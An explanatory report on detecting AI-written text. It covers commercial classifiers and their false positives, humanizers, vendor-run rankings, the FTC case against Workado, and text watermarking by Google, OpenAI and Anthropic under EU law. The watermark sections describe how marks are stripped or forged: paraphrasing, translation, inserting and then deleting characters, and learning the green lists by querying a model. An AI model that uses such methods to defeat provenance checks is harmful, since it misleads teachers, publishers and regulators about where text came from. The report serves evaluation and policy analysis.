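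Commercial products have the same weakness. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. In an undated company comparison, *GPTZero vs Copyleaks vs Originality*, Barlow and Napier found that Originality.ai caught 98% of text from GPT-4o but only 32% from GPT-5 and 7% from GPT-5 mini. GPTZero has an obvious interest in that result, but the academic study found a drop at the same point.

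### Human text that AI has edited

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, first compared four commercial detectors on plain human and AI articles in Arabic. Originality.ai was the most accurate. It correctly labeled 92% of the human articles and all the AI ones, for an accuracy of 96%, compared with 80% for the runner-up, ZeroGPT.

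The researchers then asked ten language models to polish the human articles, changing about 10% of each. Originality.ai flagged 88% of those polished by Mistral or Gemma-3 as AI-written. The researchers present these results as false accusations against people who had used AI "slightly".

Some models followed the instruction to make only minor changes more closely than others. The researchers measured word overlap, the number of words two versions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. After Gemma-3's edits, the overlap was only 45%, below the 60% the researchers required for a minor change. Claude Sonnet 4's edits left an overlap of 89%, and Originality.ai still accepted 90% of its versions. The amount of editing only partly explains the results, since Mistral and Llama 4 both left an overlap of about 65%, but Originality.ai accepted 12% of one model's articles and 71%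 of the other's. The tests of commercial detectors used only 100 human articles because the researchers had to paste the texts in by hand.

In 2026, Karr and colleagues found a similar pattern in English. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash reworded them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, though some of those authors may already have used AI. Karr and colleagues call these light edits, but they prompted the model for better, more human-sounding prose and did not limit it to correcting grammar.

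Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. A publisher who pays for unassisted writing would want to know that Gemini had reworded an article, but a university that allows language help would be punishing permitted work if it acted on the flag. GPTZero's separate class for polished text is a sensible response, and Adam and colleagues report that it correctly labelled 90% of 4,631 such texts. But GPTZero puts this class under "AI", so a teacher who reads only the top-level verdict would still see "AI".

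### Humanizers

A humanizer rewrites AI text so that detectors will take it for human. Tests of humanized text disagree wildly.

| Test | Humanizer | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, September 2025 | StealthGPT | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| Adam and colleagues, February 2026 | Nine services and other paraphrasing methods | 50% | 7% | 43% |
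| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Undetectable AI | 97–99% | 96% | Not tested |

The ranges in the first row cover different genres and models, and those in the last row cover two periods of abstracts. GPTZero did unusually well in its own test. The company used humanizers from the same list it had used for training examples, so the test does not show how well its detector works on an unfamiliar one. Pangram's near-perfect result against StealthGPT in 2025 likewise did not predict its failure against Undetectable AI a year later.

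Rewriting text to evade detection can also change what it says. In one sample that Jabarian and Imas print, StealthGPT rewrote a news story about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate and added a court defeat that the original did not mention. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Karr and colleagues measured how often humanized text kept its meaning.

### Non-native writers

The best-known claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers is still based on a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors. More recent evidence suggests that the bias depends heavily on the detector.

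Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is good evidence because the essays were real and many of the writers were not native speakers. But applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many students, and GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector.

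Some free detectors still perform very badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had submitted to an editing service. The test did not include any of the five products. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple word statistics, a category that includes perplexity, flagged almost everything.

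The study also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. If poor English caused the flags, editing should have reduced them. Editing lowered the rate for one trained classifier from 17% to 8%, but raised it from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT. Detectors evidently react to style but differ in which styles they penalize.

### Copyleaks and Turnitin

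There is little independent evidence on Copyleaks. In March 2025, Alshammari and Rao tested it on 49 human answers from question-and-answer sites and 49 answers that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave to the same questions. It rated every human answer 100% human, but with only 49 texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The DeepSeek answers received an average AI score of 98.8%. The average fell to 71% for text from DeepSeek's reasoning mode that had gone through a humanizer, compared with 52% for GPTZero.

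Barlow and Napier put Copyleaks's false positive rate at 5.3% and its detection rate at 86.9%. But in their breakdown by language model, Copyleaks's detection rate is never above 77.7%. Either the breakdown leaves out a large share of the texts or one set of numbers is wrong.

Recent tests mostly leave out Turnitin, although it matters more to students than any other detector. It sells to institutions, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine. Turnitin ranked first among 14 tools that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested in 2023, but no tool reached 80% accuracy. The test was small and used text from early versions of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well Turnitin performs in 2026.

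### When sellers do the testing

GPTZero and Originality.ai have each published rankings that put their own detector first, GPTZero in its own comparisons and Originality.ai in a round-up of outside studies. One of the older results in Originality.ai's favour comes from RAID, a 2024 collection of more than six million AI texts in English, on which its detector scored highest among the commercial detectors tested. The eleven language models that generated those texts are now long out of date.

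Originality.ai also celebrated the Arabic study in a press release. The company's detector came first on unedited text, but the study's main finding was that detectors, including Originality.ai's, wrongly label human writing as AI-generated when it was polished with AI.

A seller can produce such a ranking without false numbers by choosing the texts, the rival's version, the threshold or which study to publicize. Adam and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and call for a public, regularly updated benchmark. Their own paper shows the need for one, since its text credits Originality.ai with catching more AI-written paper reviews than Pangram, while its results table has Originality.ai at 94.9% and Pangram at 97.2%.

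In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, of advertising its detector as 98% accurate without adequate evidence. According to the complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to handle only academic writing, although the company had advertised the detector for a much broader range of material.

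The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detector works unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence and notify its customers of the settlement. CyberScoop reported that the company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

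## Watermarking as an alternative to detection

A company that sells a trained classifier can measure its error rates only on sample texts, and those rates may not hold for other texts. Watermarking avoids this problem, but it requires whoever runs the language model to build a pattern into the text that someone with the right key can later test for. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some of their models' text.

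### The green list

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. The watermark adds three steps:

1. A function combines a secret key with the preceding token to produce a number.
2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
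3. The software adds a small bonus, δ, to the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks a token at random as usual.

The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always green. The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. If the model would otherwise be equally likely to write "overcast" (green) and "grey" (red), the bonus raises the chance of "overcast" from 50% to 88%. But if a red word had a 99.9% chance, the combined chance of the green alternatives rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore affects the text mainly where several words are plausible.

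To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. In T tokens of unmarked text, about γT should be green, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If g tokens are green, the result is this many standard deviations above the expected number:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07. Unmarked text would reach a count of 130 (z = 4.2) about once in 90,000 times, and a count of 110 (z = 1.4) about once in 13.

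| Tokens | z if 55% are green (chance in unmarked text) | z if 65% are green (chance in unmarked text) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 (1 in 6) | 3.0 (1 in 740) |
| 200 | 1.4 (1 in 13) | 4.2 (1 in 90,000) |
| 400 | 2.0 (1 in 44) | 6.0 (1 in a billion) |

### False positives by arithmetic

People who write without the key don't know which tokens are green, so they cannot favour them. Each token they write is green with probability γ, so the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) explains. Whoever runs the check can choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. For a rate of 1% on 200 tokens, the threshold is 117 green tokens.

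That rate is the same for a novelist and for a student writing in a second language. A trained classifier cannot guarantee such consistency. Originality.ai, for example, had a higher rate for fiction in Epoch AI's test. Very low rates are also hard to establish by testing. Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human passages, but that result cannot rule out a true rate of about 1 in 700.

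The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. A repeated phrase gives the same test result each time, so a checker that counts every repeat will overstate the evidence. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the rate of missed watermarks is harder to predict, since it depends on how much choice the model had.

Watermarking is not subject to the argument that detection must fail as AI writing comes to resemble human writing, because the model's developer deliberately adds a difference and can keep it however well the model writes. In some designs, only someone with the key can detect the difference. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the company's method to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random to the players, but anyone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards.

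### How the mark gets lost or forged

Short and predictable texts carry little watermark signal. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right, so a watermark cannot influence the choice of word. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, the detector caught about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens, at a target false positive rate of 1%, Rijo reports. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

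Changing 25% of the words cut textGrain's detection rate to 17%. Such a large drop is plausible because replacing a word also disrupts the test for the words after it. If each green list depends on one preceding token, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 0.75², or 56%, of the tests intact. If it depends on four, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, remain intact. In the example with 130 green tokens, z would fall from 4.2 to about 2.4 with one preceding token and 1.0 with four. The version of Google's SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov (2026) ran on his own computer in *Watermark Claims Under Test* uses four.

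Rewriting the whole text weakens the watermark more. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens with software, which cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. They also forged the watermark by querying a watermarked model many times, learning enough about its lists to compose text that the detector would attribute to the model. The calculated false positive rate does not apply to such forgeries, because it holds only if the writer knows nothing about the lists.

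It also does not cover honest writers who used AI for help. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. The risk is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic accepts that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

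### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, was the first text watermark in large-scale use. Gillham's *SynthID-Text Interactive Tool* (2026), a guide on Originality.ai's website, explains the method. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, which then compete in a knockout tournament. A watermarking key and the preceding tokens determine which candidate wins each round, and the overall winner goes into the text. Google tested the system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

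OpenAI had a watermarking system for almost two years without releasing it, amid intense internal debate, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024). The newsletter *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector* reports that the system was 99.9% effective given enough new text. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, as the programmer Willison (2024) quotes from the Journal. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% expected false accusations and about 30% said they would switch to another model, according to Digital Trends.

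OpenAI gave its official reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived local paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character after each word, then delete those characters. This probably worked because the deleted characters had helped determine the pattern. OpenAI also worried that the watermark would stigmatize non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text.

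The stigma argument is about correct detections, so a more accurate watermark would not address it. The volume argument depends on the detection threshold. Among a million unmarked texts, a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false positives, and a rate of 1 in 90,000 produces about 11, but the stricter threshold misses more short watermarked texts.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted text watermarks in 2026 to comply with EU law. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude models released on or after 2 August, and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI limits its watermark in ChatGPT and Codex to eligible users in the EU, but lets businesses using its API turn it on anywhere.

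Few people can check for these watermarks. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organizations, and Anthropic limits it to selected users, including businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Google's public verification tool covers images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to Vappingo, a proofreading company. A teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-written therefore has no general way to test it for any of the three companies' watermarks.

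Outsiders also struggle to verify that a watermark is there. In September 2026 Desyatirikov ran a published test, which needs no key, on a Claude model that Anthropic says is marked. The test involves having a model choose among a few words after many different contexts, and checking whether its preferences shift with the context. Ten versions found nothing. A redesigned test found a shift in the marked model and none in two models that were then unmarked. But the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across contexts, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. After Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, one of them showed a similar shift. This is some evidence that the watermark is real, but the public still has to take a lot on trust.

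### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but models launched earlier have until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance, calls for marking that is effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". It generally requires signatories to combine several techniques, such as a watermark and signed metadata, because none is sufficient alone, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May. Metadata can provide more certainty than a watermark, but it is lost when someone copies the words into another document.

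Since the same date, publishers have had a separate duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty does not apply if the text has had genuine, documented human review or editorial control and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Much of what Originality.ai's customers buy, such as marketing copy and edited articles, would therefore need no label.

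California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but its marking requirements cover images, video and audio, not text. China has required labels on AI-generated text since 1 September 2025. Its rules call for visible notices and for hidden information in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

### Originality.ai's view

In an August 2024 update to *OpenAI Text Classifier*, Originality.ai listed three reported reasons for OpenAI's reluctance to release its watermark. The watermark would "set the bar" for accuracy but still fall short of 100%, users could remove it by paraphrasing the text with another model such as Claude or Llama, and some users would prefer their AI text to be undetectable. Originality.ai attributed these reasons to OpenAI and did not dispute them. It has a commercial interest in the question, since a free, reliable check from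 model makers would reduce demand for its paid detector.

Falling short of 100% is a weak objection to watermarking, and it applies equally to Originality.ai's own product. It is also doubtful that a watermark would set the standard for detection, at least for short texts. OpenAI's watermark detector misses about 20% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive rate. At about the same false positive rate, Pangram missed under 1% of AI text in Jabarian and Imas's test. The texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that watermarks catch more unedited text than the best classifiers do. A clearer advantage of watermarks is that the operator can set the false positive rate in advance.

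The most serious objection to watermarking is that paraphrasing can remove the watermark, and OpenAI's and Sadasivan's results both support this. Humanizers also defeat classifiers, but less predictably, because a classifier may recognise the rewriting tool's style. A watermark can still catch people who paste in a chatbot's output unchanged. Brookings, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that the realistic aim was to make evasion harder, so that most AI text from popular models would be identifiable, and that watermarks would be of limited use when the stakes were high.

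Some users prefer undetectable text, which is a commercial problem for OpenAI rather than a technical flaw in watermarking. The problem is greatest when one company watermarks its text and its rivals do not, so a law requiring them all to watermark largely removes it. Such a law does not solve the problem for open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

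### Where each method works alone

A watermark does not depend on a model's style, so if the maker marks a new model's text, it can be detected from the day of release. Trained classifiers often fail on new models, as they did with GPT-5. They also miss imitations of a particular author more often than plain AI text. A watermark should remain in such imitations if the passage is long enough, because the model still chooses the words.

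A classifier is the only option for text generated without a watermark, including everything ChatGPT wrote before October 2026 and most of what it writes outside the EU. It may also catch watermarked text that someone has paraphrased. A publisher can buy access to a classifier without asking OpenAI or Anthropic for permission.

If publishers gain access to the watermark detectors, they will have to watch the combined false positive rate. Three watermark checks and a classifier, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, would together flag almost 4% of human texts. Lowering the rate of each watermark check to 1 in 90,000 would reduce the total to about 1%, nearly all of it from the classifier.
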